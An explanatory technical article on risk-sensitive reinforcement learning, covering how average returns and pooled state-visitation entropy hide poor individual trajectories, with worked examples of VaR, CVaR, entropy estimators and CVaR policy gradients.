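# How average performance hides poor individual trajectories in reinforcement learning

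## What a mean says and does not say about single trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Researchers mostly rank policies by their average total reward over many runs, and most training methods are designed to increase that average. But two policies can have the same average even if one fails badly in a fifth of its runs and the other never does.

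One complete run, the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, is a trajectory. The sum of its rewards is its return. Chance enters through the starting state, through the actions the policy draws and through the way the environment responds. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, accordingly write the probability of a trajectory as a product: the probability of its first state, times the probability of each action given the state, times the probability of each next state given both. So a policy does not have a return. It has a distribution of returns, and the expected return is the mean of that distribution:

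J(π) = E[R(τ)] = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

Here π is the policy and R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. Everything below also applies to other scores of a single trajectory, such as state visitation entropy, which measures how evenly the agent visits the states. The spread of scores across trajectories remains even when one knows the environment perfectly. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this spread from uncertainty about the environment's rules.

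Suppose policy A scores 10 on 80% of its trajectories and 2 on the other 20%, while policy B scores 8.5 on 80% and 8.0 on 20%. Both means are 8.4, so risk-neutral training, which maximises only the mean, does not favour either policy.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Median | 10 | 8.5 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Mean of the worst 50% | 6.8 | 8.3 |

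The standard deviation does separate the two policies, but it treats scores above and below the mean alike, so anyone worried about bad trajectories needs a measure of the low end alone. For example, reflecting policy A's scores around their mean gives a policy that scores 6.8 on 80% of trajectories and 14.8 on 20%. The mean is still 8.4 and the standard deviation is still 3.2, but the worst fifth of trajectories now averages 6.8 instead of 2.

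### Measuring the low end

The usual measures come from finance. Write X for the score of a random trajectory, with low scores bad. The α-quantile of X is the smallest score x such that at least a share α of trajectories score x or less. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is another name for it:

VaR(α) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α }

At α = 0.2, VaR is 2 for policy A and 8 for policy B. VaR is the return at the edge of the bad region and does not reflect how low returns fall beyond it. If half of policy A's bad trajectories scored −500 instead of 2, its VaR(0.2) would still be 2. VaR can also change abruptly with α. Policy A's VaR rises from 2 to 10 when α goes from 0.2 to 0.21.

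Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) averages over the whole bad region:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

For policy A, VaR(u) equals 2 for every u up to 0.2, so CVaR(0.2) = 2. For the worst half of outcomes, VaR(u) is 2 over the first 0.2 and 10 over the next 0.3, so CVaR(0.5) = (0.4 + 3.0)/0.5 = 6.8. At α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes the same role for α in a learning agent, which is risk-neutral at α = 1 and gives more weight to unfavourable outcomes as α decreases.

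Many papers, including that of Mutti and colleagues, define CVaR more simply as the mean score given that X ≤ VaR(α). The two formulas agree for continuous distributions but can differ widely when a single score has positive probability. At α = 0.5, policy A's VaR is 10 and every trajectory satisfies X ≤ 10, so the simpler formula gives the overall mean, 8.4, instead of the correct 6.8. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives a definition that counts only as much of the probability at the VaR as is needed to fill the share α, and proves that the result equals the integral above. This version also changes without jumps as α varies. Between α = 0.20 and α = 0.21, the correct figure for policy A rises from 2 to about 2.4, while the simpler formula jumps from 2 to 8.4.

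Sign conventions are a second source of error. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) applies CVaR to losses, where high is bad, so CVaR at level 0.90 is the mean of the worst 10% of losses. Ashlag and colleagues apply the same formula to returns, where high is good, so taken literally it averages the best trajectories instead of the worst.

All these figures describe the true distribution of scores. Estimates from a finite batch of trajectories carry sampling error on top.

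### Why training targets the mean anyway

One reason is computational. Means break up step by step. In a task with a fixed number of steps, write Q(s, a) for the best expected return still to come after taking action a in state s. Then

Q(s, a) = E[reward now] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. This is a Bellman equation. Starting from the last step and working backwards, one number per state and action is enough to find the best policy. Nobody has to remember how the agent reached the state or what other branches the trajectory might have taken.

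CVaR does not decompose this way. Suppose every trajectory starts with a fair coin flip. Heads gives a score of 10, and tails leads to a choice between a certain 3 and policy A's lottery of 10 or 2. At the moment of choice, CVaR(0.2) is 3 for the certain option and 2 for the lottery, so the certain 3 is better. But CVaR(0.2) can also be measured from the start, over all trajectories. With the certain 3, half of them score 3, so the worst fifth averages 3. With the lottery, only 10% score 2 and the rest score 10, so the worst fifth averages 6. A backward calculation that settled the later choice first would therefore pick the certain 3, even though the lottery has the higher CVaR from the start. The lottery has the higher mean at both points.

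*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) studies tasks with a finite number of steps and no discounting of later rewards. It proves that, among continuous summaries of the return, only the mean and a family called exponential utilities can be optimised exactly by this backward recursion. This rules out CVaR, and a separate argument rules out quantiles. Tracking the entire return distribution at every state does not make any others exactly optimisable this way.

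An exponential utility has the form (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], and a negative λ makes it risk-averse. With λ = −1, policy A gets about 3.6 and policy B about 8.4. The computational argument therefore does not require risk-neutrality, at least without discounting. With an ordinary discount factor, exponential utilities lose the property too. Marthe and colleagues also describe a workaround for CVaR, which is to add the reward collected so far to the state so that the agent can act on it. They say the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that when rewards are undiscounted and the horizon is finite, dynamic programming over whole distributions can maximise any expected utility, including the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold.

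The other reason is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If this is right, a complaint about the mean is really a complaint about a badly chosen reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact assumptions the hypothesis requires. Preferences over uncertain histories must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth axiom about time. Roughly, under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two possible futures may scale the strength of the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but may not reverse the preference.

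Wanting to avoid bad trajectories can break these axioms. The coin example breaks independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Bowling and colleagues give a case that breaks the fifth axiom. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it, and its designer penalises variance in the total. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. No reward that depends only on the latest step can make an agent that maximises a mean do this, because the right choice depends on the first number. Enlarging the state fixes this problem too. The hypothesis therefore holds only for people whose goals fit the axioms or who are willing to redesign what the agent observes.

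### What a mean guarantees

A good mean does rule some things out, provided that scores have a ceiling. Let no trajectory score more than M, let the mean be μ, and let p be the share of trajectories scoring r or less, for some r below M. Those trajectories contribute at most p·r to the mean and the others at most (1 − p)·M. Hence μ ≤ p·r + (1 − p)·M, and rearranging gives

p ≤ (M − μ)/(M − r)

With M = 10, μ = 8.4 and r = 2, the bound is 1.6/8, or 20%. Policy A reaches it, with exactly 20% of its trajectories at 2, so no tighter bound can be derived from the mean and the ceiling alone. Policy B is far below the bound.

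Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on CVaR. The worst share α of trajectories contributes α·CVaR(α) to the mean, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)·M, so CVaR(α) ≥ M − (M − μ)/α. At α = 0.2 the bound is 2, and policy A again meets it exactly. At α = 0.01 the bound is −150, which is too low to give much assurance. The limits are much tighter when the mean is close to the ceiling M. At μ = 9.9, at most 1.25% of trajectories can score 2 or less.

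Unlike returns, safety costs are better when lower, and the best possible value is zero. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a safety cost of 0 in 90 of 100 trajectories and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its trajectories average 100. In general, the worst tenth can average up to ten times the mean.

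Trained agents can come close to that limit. Tetteh and Fleming ran standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same cost budget of 25. On one task, a method called Constrained Policy Optimization passed the usual test with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of trajectories averaged 139. With a mean of 19, the worst tenth could average at most 190. The method also performed poorly, with a mean return of 2.9, while three others reached about 25. The usual test would reject those three, since their mean costs were over budget. But two algorithms with similar mean costs on that task, 52 and 55, had worst tenths averaging 134 and 229.

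Like the table, the training rule in several of these algorithms does not account for differences between individual trajectories. It adjusts a penalty according to how far the mean cost exceeds the budget, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same adjustment, even if their worst trajectories are very different.

### Heavy tails, strictly and loosely

In probability theory, "heavy-tailed" has a narrower meaning than it does when people use it, as they often do, to describe a distribution like policy A's. A score X has a heavy upper tail if E[exp(tX)] is infinite for every t > 0, and a heavy lower tail if −X meets the same condition. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) describes a heavy tail as one that is heavier than exponential. With each equal step outwards, the probability remaining in an exponential tail shrinks by the same factor, while in a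 heavy tail it shrinks by a smaller and smaller factor.

The Pareto distribution, a power law, is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Its tail probability P(X > x) is proportional to x raised to the power −a, so doubling x divides that probability by 2 to the power a, however large x already is. Some of its moments are infinite, including the mean when a is small. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed, is a less obvious case because all its moments are finite, but it still counts as heavy-tailed, as *Economic Networks* (2022) explains.

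Policy A fails the test because it has only two possible scores, and an average of two finite numbers is finite. More generally, *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that any distribution with bounded support is light-tailed. Many reinforcement learning tasks have bounded returns. If a task lasts at most 1,000 steps and each reward lies between −1 and 1, every return lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so no policy can have a heavy-tailed return in the strict sense.

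In the loose sense, "heavy-tailed" describes how a histogram looks. Mutti and colleagues plotted the scores of 200 trajectories from a policy trained for the mean and called the distribution "heavy-tailed towards lower outcomes", meaning that a visible group of trajectories scored far below the rest. Policy A also has such a group, since a fifth of its trajectories score two standard deviations below the mean. The difference from the strict sense matters in practice because Policy A's worst score is 2 however many trajectories one runs, whereas with a strictly heavy lower tail, a long enough series of runs will eventually produce a score below any previous worst.

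### A bad minority and a lucky few

Policy A's good mean is misleading because it hides a minority of bad trajectories. The typical trajectory is better than the mean, since the median is 10.

A mean can also be far above what most trajectories score. A policy that scores 840 on 1% of trajectories and 0, a complete failure, on the rest also has a mean of 8.4. Lognormal scores have a similar gap, but they vary smoothly instead of splitting into two values. If the natural logarithm of the score has standard deviation 2, the mean is about 7.4 times the median and 84% of trajectories score below the mean. Scores tend to follow this distribution when rewards multiply from step to step instead of adding.

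The median reveals the jackpot policy's poor typical performance, since it is 0. It does not reveal policy A's bad trajectories, and it ranks policy A above policy B. CVaR(0.2) is low for both troubled policies, at 2 for policy A and 0 for the jackpot policy, but it does not show whether trajectories outside the worst fifth are also bad. Raising α to 0.8 distinguishes the two policies, because CVaR rises to 8 for policy A and stays at 0 for the jackpot policy.

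For a given mean, the share of trajectories that can score 0 or below depends on the maximum possible score, M. If M is 10, a mean of 8.4 allows at most 16% of trajectories to score that low. If M is 840, the same mean allows up to 99%, which is the share under the jackpot policy.

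## Scoring exploration one trajectory at a time

Returns exist only where an environment pays rewards. In many tasks rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever finds one, and it then has nothing to learn from. One remedy is to train the agent to explore before giving it any task, which requires a score for exploration itself. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed the entropy of the agent's state visits, and much later work adopted it. For a distribution d over states, the entropy is

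H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

The entropy, computed here with natural logarithms, is 0 when all visits go to one state and log n when they are spread evenly over n states. High entropy is useful because the reward in a later task could be anywhere, so the agent should reach every state reasonably often. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) adds that when the later task is to reach an unknown goal, an even spread of visits is the best starting point for the worst-case goal.

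The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues turns the problem into a series of ordinary reward problems. In each round it estimates how often the current policy visits each state, sets the reward for a state at roughly minus the logarithm of that frequency, and trains a new policy on this reward. A state with 1% of the visits gives a reward of about 4.6, while a state with half of them gives about 0.7. The algorithm then adds the new policy, with a small weight, to a mixture of policies. To run the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of a trajectory and keeps it to the end. With enough rounds, the entropy of the mixture's visits comes as close to the maximum as one likes, but this entropy is calculated from visits averaged over all trajectories.

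### Averaging visits before taking the entropy

For a trajectory τ of T steps, the visitation frequency of a state is the share of steps spent there:

d_τ(s) = (number of steps in s) / T

Averaging d_τ(s) over all the trajectories of a policy π gives d_π(s) = E[d_τ(s)]. Pooled entropy, H(d_π), is the entropy of this average. Single-trajectory entropy, H(d_τ), is a random quantity with one value per trajectory.

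Suppose an environment has four rooms, each counted as one state, and an agent picks a room at random and stays there. Averaged over trajectories, it spends a quarter of its time in each room, so its pooled entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum. Yet every trajectory has entropy 0. If a second agent visits all four rooms in every trajectory and spends equal time in each, its pooled entropy and the entropy of each trajectory are both log 4. Pooled entropy therefore doesn't distinguish the two agents. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues could return the first agent as a mixture of four policies that each stay in one room.

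The gap is still log 4 when the rooms are larger. If each room has 25 cells and the agent covers its chosen room evenly, a single trajectory scores log 25 (about 3.2), and the pooled visits score log 100 (about 4.6).

In general, entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[H(d_τ)] ≤ H(d_π)

and the size of the gap is

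H(d_π) − E[H(d_τ)] = E[KL(d_τ ‖ d_π)]

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) measures how far p is from q. The gap is zero only if all trajectories have the same visitation frequencies. A low pooled entropy therefore rules out a high average over single trajectories, but a high pooled entropy does not rule out an average of zero.

Even the average of single-trajectory entropies can hide bad trajectories, just as a mean return can. An agent that divides its time evenly among four rooms on half of its trajectories and stays in one room on the other half has an average entropy of log 2. An agent that always divides its time evenly between two rooms has the same average. CVaR(0.5), the mean over the worst half of trajectories, is 0 for the first agent and log 2 for the second.

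The gap between pooled and single-trajectory entropy shrinks when trajectories are long and the agent keeps moving. If a policy eventually gets from any state to any other, the visitation frequencies of a very long run converge to the same values in every run. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) maximises the entropy of this long-run distribution, which suits an agent that runs for a long time without resets. This objective does not help the agent that never leaves its room, and it can mislead when a trajectory is too short to cover the environment.

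The names of these quantities vary between papers. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) uses "visitation entropy" for the sum, over time steps, of the entropy of the state and action at each step. It also studies "trajectory entropy", which measures how unpredictable the whole trajectory is. An agent that always tours the four rooms in the same order covers every room in each trajectory, but it scores 0 on both measures because nothing about its behaviour is random.

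### Why the agent may need a memory

To tour the rooms, an agent has to remember which ones it has already seen, but it can maximize pooled entropy without that memory. Hazan and colleagues note that for any policy with memory, there is a Markovian policy, one whose choice depends only on the current state, that has the same average visits. In each state, the Markovian policy takes each action as often as the original does there, averaged over all the ways of reaching that state.

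*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. With a memory, it explores one room, comes back and explores the other. Without a memory, it chooses left or right at random each time it stands in the middle, so if the choices are fair coin flips, it enters the same room twice on half of its trajectories. (The paper treats "left twice", "right twice" and "each room once" as equally likely, which would make it two thirds.) The average visits are the same with and without the memory.

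In this example, a clock would work as well as a memory, because the agent could go left at the first step and right at the halfway point. More generally, a fixed list of actions is enough when the starting state is fixed and the moves are deterministic. When the moves have random outcomes, the agent can no longer tell from the step number where it has been.

Mutti and colleagues prove that there is always a deterministic policy with memory that maximises the average entropy of single trajectories. The best Markovian policy, which has no memory, falls short whenever it has to randomise. They tested this in an environment with three states and trajectories of nine steps, where the memoryless policies also could not use the time step. Over 100 runs, the best policy with memory produced an optimal trajectory every time. The best memoryless policy chose between two directions with equal probability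 in the middle state and often did worse.

But this requires more computation, because the agent must plan over histories instead of states. With S states and T steps, there can be S to the power T histories, which is 19,683 in the nine-step test and 10 to the power 200 for 100 states and 100 steps. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. They suggest several approximations, including remembering only the last few states, keeping a running record of visits, or searching ahead from the current position. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) uses search and plots the distribution of single-trajectory scores as well as their mean.

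### One trajectory against ten

*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) presents a learning method based on a running record of visits, called the predecessor representation. A recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, predicts the visits that would follow each possible action. This prediction is called the successor representation. Adding the record and the prediction gives a forecast of visitation frequencies over the whole trajectory, and the agent takes the action whose forecast has the highest entropy.

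The forecast averages over possible futures before the method computes the entropy. By Jensen's inequality again, this overstates the expected entropy when outcomes are uncertain. The problem disappears if the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

On single trajectories in five small environments, Jain and colleagues' method achieved 20–50% higher entropy than the baseline, Hazan and colleagues' method. Their agent visited every state within 100 steps in a two-room gridworld and within 200 steps in a four-room one. The baseline visited only about 50–60% of the states, but it reached full coverage when Jain and colleagues pooled ten or more of its trajectories. An evaluation that pooled ten trajectories would have shown full coverage for both methods, even though the baseline used at least ten times as many steps.

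Giving the baseline a recurrent network, and so a memory, did not help. This fits the theory, because the baseline was still trained for pooled entropy, which memory cannot improve. The new method was sensitive to a parameter that weights near steps against distant ones. In the four-room gridworld, it reliably searched the whole space with only one of the four values Jain and colleagues tried.

The agent that picks one of four rooms at random shows how quickly pooling hides poor individual trajectories. The table gives the expected entropy of the pooled visits and the chance that they include all four rooms.

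| Trajectories pooled | Expected entropy | Chance of visiting all four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 78% |
| No limit | 1.39 | 100% |

The right row depends on how many trajectories' data the designer will combine. A robot that gets one attempt belongs in the first row. But when many agents explore copies of the same environment and share their data, low entropy on each trajectory can be deliberate. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, study this case. If d_i is the state distribution of agent i and d is the average over m agents, then

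H(d) = (1/m) Σ H(d_i) + (1/m) Σ KL(d_i ‖ d)

This is the earlier identity with agents in place of trajectories. The first term is the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second, the diversity term, measures how much they differ. Four agents that each stay in a different assigned room have an average entropy of 0 and a diversity term of log 4. They cover all four rooms every time, whereas four agents that each pick a room at random cover them all 9% of the time.

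De Paola and colleagues train their agents to maximise the expected entropy of the visits they actually make together, with one trajectory each. Four copies of the random-room agent would score only 0.92 on this objective, so the agents have an incentive to divide up the space. Specialisation also has a statistical advantage, because De Paola and colleagues prove a bound in which a distribution with lower entropy needs fewer samples before its observed entropy is close to the true value. But if one specialist fails, no other agent covers its part of the space.

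### Estimating the entropy of one trajectory

Counting visits works only when states repeat. A robot's joint angles almost never take exactly the same values twice, so counting would give every trajectory of T steps the same entropy, log T. In their work on multiple environments, Mutti and colleagues instead estimate entropy from the distances between a trajectory's states.

For each visited state, the estimator finds the distance R to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same trajectory. In p dimensions, a ball of that radius has volume V = π^(p/2) · R^p / Γ(p/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The ball contains about k of the trajectory's T states, so the density of visits there is about k/(T·V). Averaging minus the logarithm of this density over all the visited states gives

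Ĥ = −(1/T) Σ log(k/(T·V)) + log k − Ψ(k)

The last two terms, where Ψ is the digamma function, correct a bias that depends only on k. At k = 4 they add 0.13 to every trajectory's score, so they do not affect the ranking. Trajectories with more widely spaced states score higher.

Unlike the entropy of a count, this figure can be negative, and it depends on the units. Switching every coordinate from metres to centimetres adds p · log 100, or about 9.2 in two dimensions. Scores are therefore comparable only between trajectories whose states are described by the same variables in the same units.

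With N independent samples, the estimate's random error typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (2016), which studies this type of estimator, shows that its systematic error, or bias, is at best of order N^(−2/p) in p dimensions. In up to three dimensions the bias can be negligible next to the random error, but in higher dimensions it dominates. Halving a bias of that order takes 2^(p/2) times as many samples, which is twice as many in 2 dimensions, 16 times as many in 8, and about 23,000 times as many in 29, the size of the state in one of Mutti and colleagues' robot simulations. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) shows that a weighted version of the estimator can reduce the bias.

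*Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) points out that walls and other edges also bias the estimator, which does not correct for them. Near a wall, part of the ball lies where the agent cannot go. The estimator still counts that volume, so it overestimates how spread out the visits are.

These errors are worse when each trajectory is scored separately. The 2020 method of Mutti and colleagues treats the states of a whole batch of trajectories as one sample, which provides more data but estimates pooled entropy. A single trajectory supplies only T states, and they are not independent. Consecutive states usually lie close together, so a state's nearest neighbour is often the one immediately before or after it, and the score then partly reflects how fast the agent moves. For images, distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how different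 two situations are, so Mutti and colleagues pass the images through a neural network with random weights and measure distances between its outputs. The score then also depends on that network.

Random error makes bad trajectories harder to identify because it widens the measured spread of scores and, by chance, places some ordinary trajectories among the lowest.

### Whether high entropy predicts success

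Even when computed exactly, entropy is only a proxy for performance on later tasks, though some evidence supports using it. Mutti and colleagues reported in 2020 that starting from a policy trained for pooled entropy significantly helped a standard algorithm learn simulated robot tasks. Jain and colleagues placed a goal at random in a 5×5 grid. Their agent, trained for 100,000 steps, found the goal sooner than VariBAD, a method that maintains a belief about which task it is facing, trained for 10 million. But because the goal could be in any cell, success in this test depended almost entirely on covering the grid.

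*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent does not know which of two possible worlds it is in. From the start state, the action TEST leads to a final state that reveals the world, while RANDOM leads to one of the two final states with equal probability. The agent then stays in that state. RANDOM spreads the average visits over more states, so every policy that maximises pooled entropy chooses it and learns nothing about the world. Single-trajectory entropy would not fix this, because either action produces a trajectory with the start state and one final state, so the two actions score the same.

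Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared entropy with success in trained agents. They used three tasks from MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds where the layout changes every episode and the agent must use objects in the right order. Each task also had a version with a distractor that added random, action-dependent noise to the agent's observations. The agents trained without task rewards, with five runs per method in each setting. Joseph and colleagues computed the entropy of each episode's visits to grid cells and averaged it over the last 10% of training. They plotted this average against total successes during training for six methods in six settings.

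Two methods that reward variety, E3B and APT, had the highest entropy. E3B rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the same episode, and it had among the fewest successes in all six settings. APT rewards the agent for distance from neighbouring states, a measure similar to the estimator above. In the ObstructedMaze task without the distractor, APT had about twice as many successes as CIG, the method that Joseph and colleagues propose, but it had no such advantage in the other five settings despite its high entropy. With the distractor in ObstructedMaze, APT had almost no successes, although its entropy was still the highest at about 2.75. That is equivalent to even visits to about 16 cells if the figure uses natural logarithms.

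CIG had lower entropy than both other methods in all six settings, but it had the most successes in five of them. In one of those five, its confidence interval overlapped with APT's. CIG rewards the agent for going where five learned models of the environment make different predictions about what happens next. It subtracts the part of that difference that earlier steps in the same planned trajectory already account for. The models tend to make similar predictions about the average effect of pure noise, so the agent earns no lasting reward from the distractor.

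These results show that entropy over grid cells is a poor guide for choosing between exploration methods on such tasks. They are weaker evidence that spreading visits across cells doesn't help, because the methods differ in many ways besides entropy. The entropy figures also come from the end of training, while successes accumulated throughout. Success can lower the entropy, since a MiniGrid episode ends when the agent completes the task. Entropy over cells also ignores whether the agent is carrying a key or has opened a door, which matters a great deal in these tasks. Because Joseph and colleagues averaged over episodes, their comparison doesn't show whether an agent's low-entropy episodes were the ones that failed.

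*Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) tests an objective that rewards the agent at each step for the entropy of the states and actions it is likely to visit from then on. Compared with objectives based on pooled visits, this improved coverage within individual trajectories but slightly reduced it across trajectories. When the agents also had a task to perform, most methods did about equally well.

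## Training on the worst share of trajectories

A policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Policy gradient methods run the policy, estimate how its average score would change with θ, and move θ a small step in the direction that raises it. With one change to the formula for this estimate, the procedure maximises CVaR(α), the mean score of the worst share α of trajectories, instead of the mean over all of them.

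### From the mean to the tail

The mean score is J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ), so its gradient is Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ). Since ∇P(τ) = P(τ) · ∇log P(τ), this is an average that the agent can estimate from its own trajectories:

∇J = E[(R(τ) − b) · ∇log P(τ)]

The constant b, called a baseline, does not change the estimate's average, because probabilities sum to 1 and ∇log P(τ) therefore averages to zero. A good choice of b, such as the mean score, makes the estimate less noisy. The agent does not need to know the environment's transition probabilities, because P(τ) is a product in which only the action probabilities depend on θ. ∇log P(τ) is therefore the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps of the trajectory.

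Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the counterpart for CVaR. Let f(z) be the probability density of scores and let ν be the VaR at level α. For continuous scores,

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, over all z ≤ ν

Changing θ changes the density and also moves the limit ν, so the derivative has two parts:

∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + ν f(ν) ∇ν ]

The second part is awkward because ∇ν is hard to estimate. But the share of scores below ν is α by definition, whatever θ is, so the derivative of that share must be zero:

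∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(ν) ∇ν = 0

Replacing f(ν) ∇ν with −∫ ∇f(z) dz removes ∇ν and leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − ν) ∇f(z) dz, over all z ≤ ν

Tamar and colleagues then extend this from scores to whole trajectories, which gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ 1{R(τ) ≤ ν} · (R(τ) − ν) · ∇log P(τ) ]

The factor 1{R(τ) ≤ ν} equals 1 for trajectories that score no better than the VaR, ν, and 0 for the rest. Dividing by α makes the result an average over the tail rather than over all trajectories. At α = 1, ν is the highest possible score, so the factor is 1 for every trajectory and the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient with ν as its baseline.

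Unlike an optional baseline, ν must be subtracted when α is below 1, because ∇log P(τ) does not average to zero within the tail and subtracting a different constant changes the answer. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with scores that are normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises every score by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the formula gives 1 − 0.80θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. (The paper prints the opposite sign on the θ term, which would put the reversal below −1.25.) When θ is high, most of the worst scores are still positive, so the uncorrected formula makes those trajectories more likely.

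In practice, the agent runs N trajectories, sorts their scores and uses the score at position αN, rounded up, as its estimate of ν. This estimate and the gradient are both slightly biased. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and that the procedure converges to a local optimum if the batches grow slowly during training.

### One batch under both rules

Suppose ten trajectories score 1, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 13, and α = 0.2. The mean is 8, and the estimated VaR is the second-lowest score, 3. The table shows the number that multiplies ∇log P(τ) for each trajectory. The ordinary rule uses the mean as its baseline.

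| Score | Ordinary policy gradient | CVaR policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 8 (two trajectories) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 10 (two trajectories) | +0.2 | 0 |
| 11 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 13 | +0.5 | 0 |

A negative weight makes the actions in that trajectory less likely, and a positive weight makes them more likely. Under the CVaR rule, only the worst trajectory changes the policy. The trajectory that scored 3 passes the filter, but its score equals the estimated VaR, so its weight is zero.

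CVaR weights are never positive, so the CVaR rule only takes probability away from the actions in bad trajectories. That probability shifts to other actions, whether or not they worked well elsewhere in the batch. The ordinary rule also reinforces the actions in good trajectories.

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, so each update used the 50 lowest-scoring games. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. This rewards a player for building up a deep gap and filling it in one move, but the tall stack can end the game early. The CVaR method and the ordinary method started from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR policy ended with a lower mean and a higher CVaR than the ordinary one. It also had fewer very low scores over 10,000 games and avoided deep gaps more strongly.

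### What happens to the spread

CVaR training often narrows the distribution of scores. The safer actions that prevent low scores usually prevent some high scores too, as in Tetris. If good trajectories already reach the maximum score, raising the lowest scores must also narrow the range.

But the formula does not penalize spread above the VaR. Changing the best score in the batch from 13 to 1,300 would leave every CVaR weight the same. A policy that scores 8.1 on 60% of trajectories and 100 on the rest has a CVaR(0.2) of 8.1, slightly better than policy B's 8.0. It would therefore rank above policy B under CVaR training, although its standard deviation is 45 and policy B's is 0.2.

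Spread within the tail does not affect CVaR either. A worst fifth that scores 4 every time has the same CVaR(0.2) as one split evenly between 0 and 8. Someone who values consistency itself needs a different objective, such as one that penalizes variance, but this would also count the scores of 100 against the new policy.

### Why learning can stop

The CVaR rule is wasteful because, at α = 0.05, the agent learns from only five of every 100 trajectories it runs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) proves that drawing trajectories directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, if the VaR estimate is accurate. At α = 0.05, the variance would fall at least twentyfold.

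A worse problem is that a policy can stop learning when many bad trajectories have the same score. Policy A scores 10 on 80% of trajectories and 2 on 20%. Suppose it is trained at α = 0.2 with batches of ten. If a batch contains two or more bad trajectories, the estimated VaR is 2, and every trajectory that passes the filter has weight 2 − 2 = 0. If it contains none, all the scores are 10 and the weights are again 0. The policy changes only when a batch has exactly one bad trajectory, which happens 27% of the time. If the policy failed on half of its trajectories, this would happen only 1% of the time.

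The derivation assumed continuous scores, which rules this case out, but many tasks pay whole-number rewards. Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance of escape. Suppose the worst share β of trajectories all have the same score, and β is larger than α. The probability that any of the next n updates gets past this flat region is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

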